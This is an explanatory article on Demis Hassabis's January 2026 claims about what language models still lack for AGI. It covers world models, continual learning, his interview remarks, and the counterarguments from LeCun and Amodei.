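# Demis Hassabis's January 2026 claim that language models lack world models and cannot reach AGI alone

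## What language models, world models and AGI are

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, argued that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, still lack some of what artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need. He named world models, the ability to keep learning after release, and the ability to pose new scientific questions. Hassabis studied computer science and cognitive neuroscience, co-founded DeepMind, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In August 2026 he gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Pichai and Hassabis's message to staff, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

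People who argue about Hassabis's claim often mean different things by "LLM", "world model" and "AGI", and defining these terms clears up some of the disagreement.

### How developers train a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A vocabulary typically contains 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026). To write, the program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

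In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers run the network over existing text and make it predict each next token. *RLP* (2025) traces this method to Claude Shannon's 1951 work and describes it as standard for LLMs. The loss, which measures the network's error, is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next.

Suppose the training text contains "the glass fell and broke", and each word is one token. If the network is given "the glass fell and" and assigns "broke" a probability of 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. At a probability of 0.1 the loss is 2.30, and at 0.01 it is 4.61. An algorithm then works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and makes those changes. It repeats this many times, because the training text usually contains 1 to 20 trillion tokens, according to Krishnamurthy.

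The formula has no separate penalty for wrong words. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) explains that their probabilities fall only because the total must stay at 1, so the other words, such as "sang" and "melted", together lose whatever probability "broke" gains. The formula also contains nothing about glass, so if the next document described a glass that fell and bounced, training would push the network towards "bounced". But a network can hardly predict trillions of tokens well without learning many regularities, including some about glasses, stone floors and carpets. Much of the dispute is about whether it has then learned how glasses behave or only how people write about them.

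After pre-training, language models go through post-training. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm changes the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two common forms. In one, the reward is based on which answers people prefer. In the other, it is based on whether the result is correct, which works for tasks like mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer.

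The reward usually applies to a whole answer, not to single words. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a simple procedure called STaR. The model writes answers to a set of problems. The developers throw away every answer with a reward of 0, train the model on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss, and repeat the process with the improved model. If two out of ten answers to a problem are correct, the model trains on those two, and the next round should contain more correct answers. Other algorithms directly raise the expected reward, which is the average reward over the answers the model would give.

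In pre-training, the right token is the one that some writer happened to use, while in reinforcement learning it is any token that helps to reach a rewarded answer, including reasoning steps that nobody ever wrote down. "It just predicts the next word" is therefore a fair description of how a current model produces text, but a poor description of what its developers trained it to do. This difference has become more important. The Safety Report attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use, much of which goes into long chains of intermediate steps before the answer.

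When training ends, the weights normally stay as they are. Changing them requires a loss or a reward, and ordinary use supplies neither, because users' questions don't come with correct answers. The program only runs the network forwards. What the user types influences the answers only while it remains in the context window, the stretch of input that the model can take into account at one time (Krishnamurthy gives about 100,000 tokens as typical). Developers update released models by running further rounds of training themselves and by connecting the models to databases of recent facts. Updating the weights continuously during use is harder, partly because new training can damage old knowledge, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

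The term "language model" is also now used rather loosely. The Safety Report lists images and audio alongside text as pre-training data, and describes GPT-5 as processing all three. Hassabis told the journalist Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that his company had designed Gemini from the beginning to handle images and video too. So the argument that a system trained only on text cannot know what a falling glass looks like may be sound, but it does not apply to Gemini. An argument that applies to Gemini would need a different basis, such as the difference between watching a recording of a falling glass and pushing a glass to see what happens.

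The claim that "LLMs alone will not reach AGI" depends on what "alone" excludes. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that combines several models with web access and other software. The criticism that LLMs cannot remember last week's conversation is true of a network with fixed weights on its own, but may be false if the same network can read and write a file of notes. Hassabis often avoids this problem by referring to "foundation models", which are large networks trained on broad data of any kind and then adapted to many uses.

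### What a world model is

There is no agreed definition of a world model, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, admits at the outset. Most technical definitions do share a core, though, which is a prediction of this form:

p(next state | state, action)

A world model gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and an agent's action. Say the state is a wine glass two centimetres from the edge of a table, above a stone floor, and the action is a five-centimetre push towards the edge. A decent world model might give a probability of 0.9 to broken glass on the floor, and divide the rest between an intact glass on the floor and a glass still on the table. The probabilities would be completely different for a push in the other direction. The model is useful because its predictions depend on the action, so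 a system can compare the results of several pushes in the model before it moves its arm. To look further ahead, the system feeds the predicted state back into the model, although errors build up with each step.

Real agents never see the whole state. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), from computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, distinguishes the state, which is a complete description of what is happening, from observations, which give an agent only a partial view. For example, a camera in front of the glass does not show the crack at the back. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes a step in which the system infers the hidden state from everything it has observed and done so far. The paper's fuller formula predicts the next observation and the reward as well as the next state.

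World models resemble language models in that both give probabilities for what comes next. Since a sentence can describe an action, a language model also gives probabilities for how "she pushed the glass off the table and it ..." will continue. But these are primarily probabilities about sentences, and writers mention the glass that broke but seldom the plastic cup that fell and was fine. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, a useful world model must predict how things change when an agent acts on them, not only which observations tend to occur together. Training on text does not guarantee this ability, but does not rule it out, since text contains many reports of what people did and what happened next.

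The idea of a world model predates modern computers. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thinking works by translating outside events into symbols, operating on the symbols, and translating the result back. An engineer can use this process to find out whether a bridge will carry a train without building test bridges. Craik argued that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions in its head could try out alternatives and react to situations before they arose. He added that a model need not look like the thing it models. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys and levers, looked nothing like the sea, but it combined oscillations so that the result followed the tide.

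Early AI researchers wrote world models by hand. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, could answer questions about blocks on a table, but the method did not extend to realistic settings, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on world models and declared that "the world is its own best model". Around 1990 Richard Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber instead had the machine learn its model from experience. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber revived this approach with modern neural networks and showed that an agent could train entirely inside the simulation its own model produced.

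Today's debate mixes at least three senses of the term.

One kind of world model is a representation inside a network. When developers train a network to predict text or the moves of a board game, its internal activity may come to mirror the situation the text or moves describe, such as the position on the board, though nobody designed it to. Researchers look for this by training a small model, called a probe, to read the position from that activity. Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 that such searches were finding loose collections of rules of thumb more than coherent models.

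Another sense of "world model", the closest to Craik and to the formula above, is a learned simulator used for planning. The rest of the system can query it about the result of an action, such as moving an arm left. The simulator does not have to generate images. DeepMind's MuZero, which reached superhuman play in several games without access to their rules, predicted only the quantities that its planning needed.

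In the most recent sense of the term, a world model is a program that generates interactive video, such as Google's Genie. When a user presses a key, the program produces the next frames of a scene, as if the user were walking through it. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) contrasts these programs with ordinary video generators, which accept only one instruction, at the start. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) describes how the term spread from planning to generated worlds as generative models grew.

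A system can have any one of these without the others. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* notes that a model that produces ugly pictures may still capture the state that matters for a decision, while a video generator with very realistic output may be useless for controlling a robot. World Labs gives the example of a city in generated video that looks flawless from the air but becomes incoherent when someone tries to drive through it. Craik's pulleys also suggest that a model shouldn't be judged by how closely it looks like the thing it models.

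"LLMs lack world models" could thus mean at least three things. It could mean that their hidden representations contain no model of the world, which researchers can check by examining the networks. It could mean that they lack a simulator for planning, which is close to true by construction for a plain LLM, though whether it needs a separate simulator is an open question. It could also mean that they cannot generate interactive video, which is true of any model that outputs only text, but it is hard to see why that alone should matter for intelligence. Hassabis moves between the second and third meanings. He told Kantrowitz that DeepMind's video generator Veo was a step towards a world model, by which he meant a system that understands the mechanics and causality of the world, and he thought AGI would need one to make long-term plans.

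### What counts as AGI

Hassabis uses a demanding definition of AGI: a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He justifies it in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) by arguing that the human brain is the only proof so far that general intelligence is possible, so nobody can be sure a system is fully general until it matches everything brains are known to have done. In the conversation with Kantrowitz, he stressed that "all" includes coming up with a theory like general relativity and creating a new genre of art. He also wanted physical intelligence, the bodily skill of an athlete.

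No single person meets this standard. When Kantrowitz suggested that such a system would really be a superintelligence, Hassabis disagreed, because individual humans such as Einstein had done these things. That is a good reply for each ability separately, but a weaker one for a single machine with all of them, since Einstein was not also a pioneering painter and an Olympic athlete. The standard is the best that humans have achieved collectively, and a machine could do the work of almost any office employee and still fall well short of it.

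Others set a lower standard for AGI. On a World Economic Forum podcast in early 2026, Benjamin Larsen said the working definition of the Forum's expert council on AGI was a system that can perform tasks requiring human-like cognitive function in "a range of digital settings". Larsen said some systems could already do that to some extent, though they did not yet switch between domains as easily as people do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had forecast a model that works at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields, a high standard that does not obviously include athletics or creating a new genre of art. Sam Altman of OpenAI, by Kantrowitz's account, considered AGI badly defined and wished everyone could agree it had already passed. Hassabis answered that AGI should not become a marketing term.

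A model might take in text, images and sound and do most desk work well, but have fixed weights and be unable to fold a shirt. Under the Forum's definition, it would be AGI or close to it, because a detailed model of how shirts behave is optional. Under Hassabis's definition, it would not be AGI because it can't fold the shirt. Its fixed weights would probably also disqualify it, since he told Kantrowitz that learning is "synonymous with intelligence", unless what a model picks up within its context window counts as learning. People who agree about what this model can do could therefore still disagree about whether LLMs can reach AGI, because they define AGI differently.

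Two of the three things that Hassabis called missing, learning and posing new questions, are part of what he means by AGI, so a system without them is not AGI in his sense. The third, world models, is not part of his definition. He sees them as a means to long-term planning in the physical world, and he could be wrong about that even if everyone accepted his definition. A system might plan well without anything that deserves to be called a world model, or a language model might already contain one.

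## What Hassabis said in January 2026

Hassabis gave at least nine interviews and public talks in January 2026, most of them in Davos. He made similar points each time in different words, and some reports presented his view as much firmer than it was.

### The interviews

CNBC released the earliest interview on 15 January, before Davos, as the first episode of its podcast The Tech Download. The episode's description, in The Tech Download's *How DeepMind Plans to Reach AGI Safely* (2026), says that current models lack reasoning, planning and continual learning, and that world models will probably converge with today's LLMs. Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026), a more detailed machine-written summary of the interview, differs on reasoning. It describes LLMs as already excellent at language and reasoning but lacking an understanding of the physical world.

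Before Davos, Hassabis also spoke to the news site Semafor about what was slowing AI down, such as shortages of memory chips and the need to divide computing power between training new models and serving users (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). World models do not come up. Hassabis also regretted that commercial pressure had made companies less open about their research. This matters if AGI still needs new ideas, because ideas spread more slowly when companies keep them private. Albergotti concluded that the commercial success of generative AI might delay whatever comes after it.

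On 20 January Hassabis appeared with Dario Amodei in a Davos session called "The Day After AGI", and the World Economic Forum has published a transcript made with speech recognition. Emily Chang interviewed him for Bloomberg, and Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) summarises the interview. He also talked to Kantrowitz in front of an audience. Kantrowitz's edited transcript, published on 29 January, has the fullest account of what Hassabis thought AGI still needed. He gave further Davos interviews to Andrew Ross Sorkin, for CNBC's *Davos 2026* (2026), and to The Economic Times, Fortune and Alex Heath of the newsletter Sources. In *Demis Hassabis on what's next for Google DeepMind*, Heath introduced him as more conservative about the pace of AI than some of his peers.

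The panel and the Kantrowitz interview are the best evidence because both transcripts give Hassabis's words in context. Stellar Moments also puts sentences in quotation marks, but it is a machine summary, so the quotations may be wrong or missing a qualifier such as "maybe". Claims found only there deserve less confidence.

### World models and the physical world

Of the claims attributed to Hassabis, the one that LLMs lack world models is the least documented. He did not make it in the panel transcript, where world models come up only in his closing remarks, and he did not quite make it to Kantrowitz either. Kantrowitz asked why he had once named Nano Banana, Google's image generator, as a system close to AGI. Hassabis switched to the video generator Veo, which he found more interesting. He argued that a model that can produce 10 or 20 seconds of a realistic scene has picked up some "intuitive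 physics", such as how liquids and objects behave. He admitted that Veo's physics was not completely accurate.

Hassabis wanted better world models mainly for planning. He said a robot should be able to "imagine many trajectories from the current situation" before it acts. For example, a system with a model of the wine glass could compare several pushes before moving its arm.

According to Stellar Moments' summary of the Tech Download interview, Hassabis said that millions of hours of video teach a model that objects fall and liquids flow, but that generating video captures only surface patterns. A useful world model would also have to run fast enough for a robot to use it while deciding what to do. This assessment of video models is harsher than what he told Kantrowitz about a week later, when he said that Veo had "sort of intuitively understood" how objects behave. Either he changed his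 emphasis between the two interviews or the summary made his criticism sound stronger than it was.

His evidence for Veo's understanding was rather weak, though. He suggested that a model can show understanding by generating a scene accurately enough to satisfy the human eye. But few viewers would notice a ball falling 10% too slowly, and a robot that relied on the same model to catch the ball might well miss it.

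Hassabis does not present world models as a replacement for LLMs in either transcript. He told Kantrowitz that Google's plan for Gemini was to "eventually converge that all into one model", including images and video. That agrees with CNBC's description of the earlier interview.

On the panel, Hassabis made the need for world models conditional. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, asked what would have changed in a year's time, Amodei named AI systems that build AI systems. Hassabis agreed that this was worth watching, and added that researchers would need to work out world models and continual learning if self-improvement did not "deliver the goods on its own". He probably expected that, if self-improvement worked, AI would find the missing methods before people did. He could also have meant that self-improving AI might reach AGI without world models, but that would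 contradict his remark to Kantrowitz that they are essential. On the first reading, LLMs could help to invent the systems that succeed them, and whether they had then reached AGI "alone" would depend on what the word is taken to mean.

### How many breakthroughs

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" before AGI. His examples were continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows, and better long-term reasoning and planning. On the panel, he spoke of "one or two missing ingredients" when discussing scientific creativity. He gave a higher number in the Bloomberg interview, according to Stellar Moments: "a small handful, less than five".

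One or two breakthroughs is a low number for such a long list, especially once world models and creativity are added. Perhaps he expected a single breakthrough to fill several gaps. For instance, a network that could safely update its own weights during use would have a better memory and need to keep less in its context window. But he didn't say this, and the items on his list may need separate solutions.

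He was also unsure whether AGI needed any breakthrough. He told Kantrowitz that it "remains to be seen" whether scaling up existing ideas would be enough, but that if pushed, he would "probably" say it would not. In the Bloomberg interview, he reportedly gave transformers, the network design behind nearly all LLMs, a 50/50 chance of being enough by themselves. The two statements are reasonably consistent, since in both he is near the middle and leans slightly towards new ideas.

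He was much more confident about foundation models. He told Kantrowitz he was sure they would be "the key component of the final AGI systems", and that the only question was whether they would be the only one.

Hassabis expected other components to be needed partly because of DeepMind's own history. AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go, combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores many possible continuations of a game and concentrates on the promising ones. AlphaEvolve, a more recent system, combines LLMs with evolutionary methods, which keep the best of many candidate solutions and vary them again. Hassabis said that discovering new knowledge might likewise need something beyond the existing methods. These examples support him by showing that hybrids can work very well, but they don't show that a larger or better-trained network could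 never have done the same without the extra parts.

Hassabis still saw plenty of room for improvement in pre-training, post-training and the extra computation that models do before answering. He said his company had found it could "wring more juice" out of the data and architectures it already had, though some people had worried that developers were running out of data.

It is not entirely clear what Hassabis meant by scaling, because he told Kantrowitz that scaling up "also involves innovation". If a developer extended reinforcement learning so that a model improved from the mistakes it made at work, Hassabis could call this either a breakthrough in continual learning or an innovative way of scaling a method from before 2026. The claim that AGI needs a breakthrough is hard to refute unless people agree in advance on what would count as one.

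This view also suits Google. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that his company's "deep and rich research bench" allowed it to pursue scaling and new ideas at full force, which is an advantage only if AGI needs both. Stellar Moments also reports him defending research that might show no results for two years, the kind of work that had produced transformers and AlphaGo. He may well be right, but he has spent his career looking for new methods and works at a company that can afford to fund that research, so he has reasons beyond the evidence to think that new methods are needed.

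### Learning after release

Kantrowitz told Hassabis that AI models have a "goldfish brain", meaning that they can search the internet and figure things out, but the underlying model does not change. Hassabis accepted that the problem was real. heise's *Google DeepMind CEO* presents the phrase as Hassabis's own view of today's AI, but the words were Kantrowitz's.

Hassabis thought DeepMind's game-playing programs had already shown a partial solution. AlphaZero learned games from scratch, and AlphaGo Zero continued to build on what it had learned. But he said games are far easier than "the messy real world". A program can play millions of games of Go against itself and get a clear result each time, whereas an office assistant has no comparable source of practice and may never get feedback on its advice. He did not know whether the methods would carry over to the real world, and hoped to combine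 them with foundation models.

Google had released its Personal Intelligence feature the week before, and Hassabis called it "baby steps" towards a model that learns about its user. He wanted more than a user's data in the context window, ideally a technique that "actually changes the model over time", and said nobody had cracked this yet. For example, an accounting firm could put a note in an AI assistant's context window that a certain client always files late. But a human accountant who had worked there for a year would also have knowledge that is hard to write down, such as a feel for which figures look wrong.

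Even so, his argument does not show that the weights have to change. He also proposed more efficient context windows, which would keep what is important and drop the rest, as he said the brain does. A model with a good enough context window of this kind might rarely need to change its weights.

### Posing questions

On the panel, Hassabis said that AI could solve existing problems and conjectures, but that "coming up with the question in the first place" was much harder. He considered this the highest level of scientific creativity. He told Kantrowitz it was good that AI systems had begun to solve some of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but that this was "far, far" from true invention or from what Srinivasa Ramanujan, the largely self-taught Indian mathematician, could do.

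He offered less of an argument for this claim than for his others. On the panel, he did say that AI was advancing faster in coding and mathematics because answers there can be verified, while in natural science verification may require making the compound or running the experiment. This explains why AI might progress slowly in chemistry, but not why it should be bad at asking questions, which is a problem in mathematics as well. The argument could be extended to questions, though, because a program can check a proof and reward the model that wrote it, but no program can check whether a new question will be worth 50 years of other people's work. If models improve mostly where developers can reward them automatically, posing questions would be among the last things they learn. Hassabis may have had something like this in mind.

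Hassabis did not think the gap was permanent, and said on the panel that he expected such systems to come. According to Telecomlive's *ET@Davos 2026* (2026), he told The Economic Times that AGI should generate new theories. The Economic Times' *ET@Davos* summarizes his main point as a prediction that machines will do original science within five to ten years.

### Consistency and long plans

In the Bloomberg interview, as summarised by Stellar Moments, Hassabis said that current AI had "jagged intelligence", excellent in some areas and poor in others. He said that handling 95% of a task is not enough for someone to hand it over and forget about it. If an agent prepares a company's tax return in 100 steps and gets 95 right, the accountant doesn't know which five are wrong and may have to check all 100, so the agent saves much less work than "95%" suggests. This was why he doubted Amodei's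 forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years.

Hassabis described a related weakness in long-term planning. He told Kantrowitz that AI systems could plan over short periods but not long ones, whereas people will spend four years on a degree to get a better job in ten years, and make such plans "quite effortlessly". The example illustrates what he meant, since a student has to connect today's lecture to a job that doesn't exist yet and keep adjusting the steps in between. It slightly overstates people's planning ability, though, because a university lays out most of the four years for its students.

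He did expect some of this to improve soon. In *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), a Davos interview that Fortune published in February, he said that people might start delegating whole tasks to agents by the end of 2026. He also predicted breakthroughs in robotics within about 18 months.

### The headlines

Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, wrote that Hassabis and Yann LeCun had both asserted at Davos that LLMs "are not a path to human-level intelligence". LeCun is a Turing Award winner who had left Meta to found a company that builds world models. The description fits his view but is misleading about Hassabis, who told Kantrowitz that he disagreed with LeCun for thinking foundation models were "some kind of dead end". Kahn did add that LeCun "went further", and later quoted Hassabis's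 remark about one or two more breakthroughs, so a careful reader could have told the two views apart.

Kahn also reported Hassabis as saying that today's AI was "nowhere near" human-level AGI. In the Kantrowitz transcript, Hassabis uses the phrase about the creativity of people like Einstein, Picasso and Mozart. His definition of AGI includes such creativity, so Kahn's version follows from what he said. But readers who think of AGI as a machine that can do most office work would conclude that Hassabis considered even this far off, which he did not say.

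*DeepMind CEO Challenges OpenAI's Strategy, Advocates for "World Models"* (2026), an article about the Tech Download interview, went further than Kahn. According to the article, Hassabis called the path of competitors such as OpenAI insufficient for AGI and announced a "strategic pivot" to world models. It also dated the interview to 19 January, four days after CNBC released it. The term "pivot" is odd because the plan was to merge world models with the LLMs that Google was already building.

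Hassabis thought that LLMs probably could not reach AGI alone, but he considered it nearly a coin toss, so "LLMs cannot reach AGI alone" overstates his view. He thought they would be a central part of AGI in either case. He disagreed much less with the people who expected scaling to be enough than with LeCun.

### His forecast

On the panel, Minton Beddoes reminded Hassabis that a year earlier he had given a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. Hassabis replied that he was "still on the same kind of timeline". Later in the session, and again to Kantrowitz, he said AGI was five to ten years away.

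Taken literally, these forecasts do not quite agree. "Five to ten years" from the panel means roughly 2031 to 2036, but a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, in December 2030, puts half of the probability before that period starts. He probably did not intend either figure to be that exact, and both can reasonably be read as a date around 2030 or in the early 2030s.

Hassabis was more cautious than Amodei, who thought that AI might be better than humans at everything in one or two years, perhaps a little longer. They differed mainly on self-improvement. Hassabis could see AI speeding up its own development in coding and mathematics, but thought that fully automating the process might require AGI in some fields, and that robots and other hardware would limit the speed. He still gave even odds that within five years a machine would match the best scientists, artists and athletes.

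### What he had already said in 2025

Hassabis's January 2026 remarks were consistent with his earlier views. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, quotes a January 2025 interview in which he complained that models were strong in some areas and surprisingly weak in others. He listed reasoning, hierarchical planning (breaking a distant goal into smaller goals, and those into steps) and long-term memory as missing, but not world models.

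In July 2025, Hassabis marvelled on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*) that video generators seemed to be learning physics just from YouTube videos. He had written physics engines for games early in his career and knew how laborious it was to program such behaviour by hand. He guessed that the models were extracting some simpler structure in how materials move. Google also promoted a 2025 podcast in which he discussed the world-model capabilities of Genie 3, its generator of interactive scenes. In *The future of intelligence*, Google DeepMind's last podcast of that year, he said that the company put half of its effort into scaling and half into innovation, and bet that AGI would need both.

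### Which parts can be checked

Hassabis described the models of January 2026 and predicted what later models would need. A model from the end of the year that plans well would count against his prediction if developers built it without a new breakthrough, but it wouldn't show that he was wrong about the models available in January. The table lists his main claims in a form that evidence could contradict.

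| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| LLMs understand physics, cause and space too poorly | An LLM predicts the results of actions about as well as people do, in situations unlike those in its training data |
| Long-term planning in the real world needs a world model | A system plans and acts well over months, and researchers find no model of its surroundings inside the network or beside it |
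| AGI probably needs at least one more breakthrough | Developers close the gaps he listed by scaling up methods they already had |
| Models do not keep learning after release | A released model gains lasting skills through use and keeps its old ones |
| AI does not pose important new questions | An AI system proposes a conjecture or theory that experts consider important, without a person steering it there |
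| AI is too inconsistent to take over whole tasks | Agents finish long and varied jobs with no more mistakes than a competent employee makes |
| AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 | AGI arrives much sooner, or progress on most of these gaps stalls |

Gemini trains on video as well as text. If it passed a physics test, that would count against the claim that current models lack physical understanding, but it would not show that a model can gain that understanding from text alone.

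Hassabis's claim about planning is hard to test because any system that plans well may contain some kind of world model, which would make him right almost by definition. Only a stronger claim, that a planner needs a separate simulator or training on video, could be proved wrong. He was clear that proving someone else's conjecture, however famous, does not meet his standard for creativity.

The forecast is the hardest to test, because a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 is compatible with AGI arriving by then and with it not arriving. It would take many such forecasts to show whether he forecasts well. The claim about breakthroughs is easier to make testable. One could count a method as new only if no major developer was using it in January 2026, and then see which of the gaps he named close without a new method.

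## How other AI leaders and researchers responded

By January 2026, most of the best-known people in AI had said publicly whether they thought LLMs could reach human-level intelligence. Many of them ran companies that would benefit if they were right. Their opinions are still evidence, because they have built these systems or studied them for decades, but their reasons are more useful than their confidence.

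### LeCun and the limits of text

Yann LeCun spoke at AI House in Davos the same week as Hassabis. According to Kahn, LeCun said that LLMs had succeeded "because language is easy" and that training on text alone would never lead to human-level intelligence.

He supports this with some arithmetic, which a Chinese news report, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), took from a recent interview. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 or 30 trillion tokens. At three bytes per token that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds up to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes per second:

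16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 MB ≈ 115 terabytes

By LeCun's calculation, a small child has already seen 115 terabytes of raw data, about as much as the largest LLMs have read. This similarity means the calculation can't show that LLMs get too little data. LeCun also needs the premise that text is the wrong kind of data because it captures only a narrow and abstract part of what people know. Bytes are a poor measure of how much knowledge data contains. Two successive glimpses of an empty kitchen are almost identical, while a page of a physics textbook condenses centuries of experiments. Children who are blind from birth get none of the 115 terabytes and still learn to reason as well as anyone else. But they do touch things and move around, so they are stronger evidence against the importance of vision than against the importance of experience.

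LeCun's other main argument is about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. He told the Davos audience that he could not imagine building them unless they could predict the consequences of their actions, which he thinks LLMs cannot do. Mowshowitz (2026) called this "Obvious Nonsense" in *AI #153*, an issue of his weekly newsletter. He did not explain why, but coding agents are the natural counterexample. A coding agent changes a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. Either it can predict the effects of its changes well enough, or it can do useful work without much prediction because mistakes are easy to undo. Either way, LeCun's conclusion is too strong for software. It is more plausible for a robot about to push a wine glass, because the robot can't undo the push.

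In Seoul in October, LeCun said that LLMs are nevertheless good at programming and mathematics because these tasks involve predictable sequences, whereas most of what happens in the physical world is much harder to predict (reported in IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). Hassabis's explanation was that a program can check the answers. LeCun's explanation implies that LLMs should remain weak wherever events are hard to predict, while Hassabis's implies that they should improve wherever developers can build an automatic check, possibly including a good simulation of a kitchen. Hassabis's explanation seems better for mathematics, since the proof of an open conjecture is hard to predict.

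LeCun has a large commercial interest in this argument. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he raised about $1 billion for his company, AMI Labs, while warning that other AI labs faced a "big bubble explosion". But he held the view long before he had the company. In a 2022 essay with the philosopher Jacob Browning, he predicted that machines trained only on language would never approximate human intelligence, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe" (quoted in Mitchell, 2023, *AI's challenge of understanding the world*). He was then at Meta, where by his own account his opinion of LLMs made him unpopular. It seems more likely that he founded the company because of his beliefs than the other way round.

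### The dispute over "general intelligence"

LeCun and Hassabis had already argued publicly in December 2025 about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun rejected the concept on a podcast, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. He gave the example of chess, which people play worse than machines because people cannot hold enough possible continuations in memory.

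Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. This follows from the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method beats any other when results are averaged over all possible problems. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and foundation models both come close to this. As for chess, he was more impressed that people had invented it with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

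The point about inventing chess is a good one. The theoretical point is too broad, because a 1980s home computer with unlimited memory and time could also run any learning program, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. In practice, what matters is how much a system can learn from limited data in a limited time, and LeCun's emphasis on specialisation is reasonable there. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, said "Demis is right", Particle News reported. His comment drew more attention to the argument but added no new reasons.

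The exchange helps explain what Hassabis meant a month later. If foundation models can in principle learn anything computable, then the breakthroughs he thought were missing are better ways of learning, and he was not describing a barrier that no LLM could ever cross. LeCun, by contrast, said on the podcast that intelligence is basically the ability to predict the consequences of actions and plan with those predictions. By that definition, a system without a world model cannot be intelligent. Hassabis thinks only that a system needs a world model to plan well, and experiments could disprove that.

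In 2026 LeCun backed a paper in which Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". According to The Decoder, they criticise existing definitions of AGI, including Hassabis's, as either impossible to measure or inconsistent. The complaint about measurement is fair, since nobody has a complete list of human cognitive abilities or a test for each one.

Not all of Hassabis's colleagues use his definition of AGI. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, said in December 2025 that a "minimal AGI" could arrive as early as 2028. He meant agents that can handle many human cognitive tasks, a much lower standard than handling all of them.

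### Amodei's argument from self-improvement

Dario Amodei's argument on the Davos panel was the most serious challenge to Hassabis, although he made it before Hassabis had mentioned any missing ingredients. It goes like this:

1. AI models become good at programming and at AI research.
2. Their developers use them to build the next models faster.
3. Those models are better still at programming and research, so the following generation arrives sooner again.
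4. Any abilities that today's models lack will therefore probably not stay missing for long.

Amodei's argument was that faster research would find whatever was missing sooner. He did not claim, or need to claim, that LLMs have world models or that AGI can do without them. His evidence was that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote code and only edited what the model produced. He thought models "might be" six to twelve months away from doing most, "maybe all," of a software engineer's work. Kahn left out both qualifications and reported this as a prediction that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year.

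Amodei admitted that AI could not speed up every part of the loop, and gave chip manufacturing and training time as examples. Simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a new model takes 12 months, with six for research and programming and six for training runs and waiting for chips. If AI makes the first half ten times faster, the total falls to 6.6 months, so progress is 1.8 times as fast. Even if research and programming took no time at all, progress would only double. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the overall speed-up is

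1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This limit is not fixed, though, because AI researchers might also discover methods that need less training.

Hassabis answered that experiments and hardware would slow the self-improvement loop outside coding and mathematics, and that some fields might need AGI first. If so, self-improvement in those fields could not be the way to reach AGI.

This is a better objection to fast progress in chemistry than to fast progress in AI. A researcher looking for a way to let models keep learning can test ideas on a computer, without a laboratory. So an AI system might close several of the gaps on Hassabis's list without doing any natural science. It would still fall short of his definition of AGI, which includes physical skills, so part of the disagreement comes from the two men's different definitions.

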